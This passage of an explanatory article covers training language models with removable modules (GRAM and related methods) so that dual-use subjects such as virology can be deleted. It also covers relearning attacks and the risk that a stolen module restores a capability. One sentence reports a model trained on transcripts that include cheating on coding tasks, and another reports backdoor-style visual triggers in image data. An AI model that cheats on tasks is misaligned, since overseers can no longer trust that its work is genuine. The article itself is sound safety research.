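Much of what a model learns from virology papers is general English and scientific style, which it can also learn from other text. Even a filtered model, which has never seen a virology paper, will therefore score well above zero. A ratio of 0.6 on virology should be compared with the filtered model's ratio, and does not mean that 60 percent of the model's virology knowledge is left.

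### Stories and dual-use papers

The team first tested GRAM on 2 million short children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. They gave four topics their own modules in a 26-million-parameter model and treated the other 44 as general text. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on the general stories alone and four that each added one of the topics. They also fine-tuned LoRA matrices for each topic on top of a filtered model, and applied MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible. These are the compute ratios:

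| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering, while relearning almost completely undid MaxEnt. LoRA had the lowest scores on the removed topics, but its model was also worse at stories in general.

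One sample story opens with a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring noise. With the module for alien encounters on, the GRAM model continues the story with Samuel meeting a small, glowing alien, but with the module off, he looks out and sees tiny robots working in the fields. The two versions are about equally coherent, whereas removing the topic of trees in the earlier gradient routing experiment led to garbled text.

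As intended, increasing the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 raised the ratio for general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. Core robustness needed a middle value of the spread. With a spread of 0, switching on a module lowered the general ratio from 0.98 to 0.87. With a spread of 1, the shared weights came to depend on the modules, and the ratio fell to 0.79 with all of them off.

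The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four dual-use subjects, each with about 40 million tokens, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or private codebase. Roland and colleagues included papers on other subjects in the general data so that the results would measure knowledge of the subject rather than familiarity with the layout of academic papers.

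GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on general text, on the subjects that were kept and on the subjects that were removed. It took one training run, whereas filtering took five to produce a model with none of the subjects and a model for each subject. Because each of GRAM's four modules can be on or off, its one run gives 16 versions of the model. Switching on all four modules together didn't reduce performance on virology, although the model had never been trained with all four on.

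LoRA on a filtered model did as well as GRAM in most of these tests and is simpler. It also suits an open-weight release, because the released model has never trained on the labelled dual-use text. But switching on several sets of LoRA matrices at once made the model worse at every subject. GRAM seems to have only a small advantage over LoRA for a developer who has good labels and needs only a public version and one full version.

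For the relearning test, the team fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM, filtering and LoRA resisted relearning about equally well, and MaxEnt mostly failed. But the attack was weak because it used only about 1 percent of the original text on each subject, while Shilov and colleagues used up to 92 million tokens on a smaller model. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that someone with much more data could partly restore a subject even in a filtered model.

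### Partial labels and larger models

GRAM's advantage is clearer when labels are missing. The team hid the labels of half the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text. For unlabelled batches, GRAM switched on every module and updated all the weights. After all modules were removed, GRAM's compute ratio on the dual-use subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

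This is good evidence for absorption in a realistic mixture of subjects, because only the model's own specialisation steered the unlabelled virology towards the virology module. However, the missing labels were random. A real classifier would be more likely to miss unusual or borderline documents, which a specialised module may also recognise least well. In a blog post about GRAM, Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors as a question for future research.

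The scaling experiment covered seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training data for larger models. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. With both methods, the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as models grew, while the ratio for general text stayed near 1. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language from virology papers, whereas large ones also learn virology, which they can't get from other text. But the ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size, and the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

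Relearning also restored less in larger models, but partly because of how the test was designed. The attacker always had about half a million tokens, which is over a fifth of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training data but only about 0.2 percent of that in the largest model's. Increasing the attacker's data with model size would better test whether resistance improves with scale.

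The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model was also unusually good at the virology it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches. In the smaller models, gradients from general text had diluted the modules' updates, and the team had compensated by using dual-use text more often. They fixed the dilution for the largest model but kept the extra dual-use text. They trained the 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter models only once each, so the scaling results are least certain at those sizes.

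### Adding removable parts to a finished model

SGTM and GRAM have to start before pre-training, but other researchers have added removable parts to models that were already trained.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, do this for image classifiers that have learned from corrupted data, such as images with wrong labels. The developer has found only some of the corrupted images. Training again without those images doesn't solve the problem, because the rest are still in the data. REM has four steps:

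1. Add new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network.
2. Unlearn the known corrupted images from the original weights with NPO, without using the retain set.
3. Train the whole network on all the data to repair the damage. Each ordinary image uses a random selection of the new neurons, but all known corrupted images share one selection. Keep applying NPO to the original weights.
4. Delete the new neurons.

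The shared selection is meant to collect the effects of corruption. The original weights have just lost the wrong associations, and NPO keeps those weights from relearning them, so the network should learn them more easily in the new neurons. If the undiscovered images follow the same pattern, their influence should also end up in the new neurons.

Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 training images in three ways, using random wrong labels, swapped labels between two classes, and a visual trigger always paired with the same class. They identified between 10 and 100 percent of the corrupted images to each method. In a small network called ResNet-9, REM correctly labeled an average of 81.2 percent of the corrupted images across these conditions, compared with 64.8 percent for NPO alone and 53.6 percent for retraining from scratch. REM and retraining both labeled about 90.5 percent of clean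 test images correctly. REM's lead over the best alternatives was smaller in a vision transformer.

The experiment shows that redirection can make up for an incomplete forget set even when the network has already learned the unwanted material. But these accuracies don't measure how easily further training would bring the corruption back. A wrong label is also a narrower target than a capability, since the network can unlearn it and still recognise the object.

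*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) applies the idea to hazardous knowledge in much larger language models. Its method, REX, uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. REX copies the experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, while general text doesn't use the copies at all and updates only the original experts. Additional losses train the router to send hazardous text to the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and lightly applies RMU to clean up the hazardous knowledge that remains.

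Deleting the added experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed MMLU accuracy by less than 3 points. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised the REX model's biology score from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. It raised the score of a model unlearned with RMU from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, close to the original model's 83.2 percent.

In the procedure that Jin and colleagues describe, the developer puts the added experts back before this fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so the experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that returns during training. An attacker who downloads the public model doesn't have these experts and has no reason to want them. The result is useful to a developer who wants to keep training a model before release, but it is much weaker evidence of resistance to attack.

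Ward and colleagues also added their modules to a pre-trained model. They trained a 32-billion-parameter version on transcripts that included cheating. After the deletion, it never cheated and solved as many coding tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts.

### Choosing capabilities in advance

Before the most expensive part of training, a developer who uses GRAM has to decide which subjects need modules. If another subject later turns out to be dangerous, there is no module to delete, and the model's knowledge of it is spread through the shared weights. The developer would then have to train again, add removable parts to the trained model, or use ordinary unlearning.

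Clustered gradient routing is an attempt to avoid naming the subjects. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) automatically groups the training data by meaning and divides the weights into separate blocks. A small router chooses which block receives most of the update from each group, while the forward pass always uses the whole network. If someone later asks for an example to be removed, the developer applies an existing unlearning method only to the block that learned most from that example's group.

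On TOFU and on MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, this preserved more general performance than the usual methods, with about the same amount of forgetting. However, the developer can't just delete a block, because each one also holds everything else it learned from its groups. A clean deletion requires choosing the subjects in advance. Forgetting here still depends on an ordinary unlearning method, so there is no particular reason to expect more resistance to relearning.

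The commitment is easier to justify when a developer wants several versions of a model. To give a vetted biosecurity laboratory a version with virology knowledge, a developer who used filtering would have to pay for another training run, whereas one who used GRAM could switch on one more module in the same model. This advantage disappears if the developer plans only a single public release, and the case for the modules then depends on how well they work when labels are missing.

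Sharing most of the weights also creates a risk. In the 800-million-parameter model, the virology module had only 49 million parameters. If someone stole it, they could attach it to a public version of the same model and restore the capability without any training. The developer would have to protect the modules, and any LoRA matrices trained on dual-use text, as carefully as a full model.

Shilov and colleagues cite OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the frontier developers that report filtering their pre-training data, but removable modules are still experimental. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody has tested the method on a frontier-scale model, and Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. That training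 could weaken the separation between the modules and the shared weights, because ordinary conversations about medicine or computer security would draw on both.
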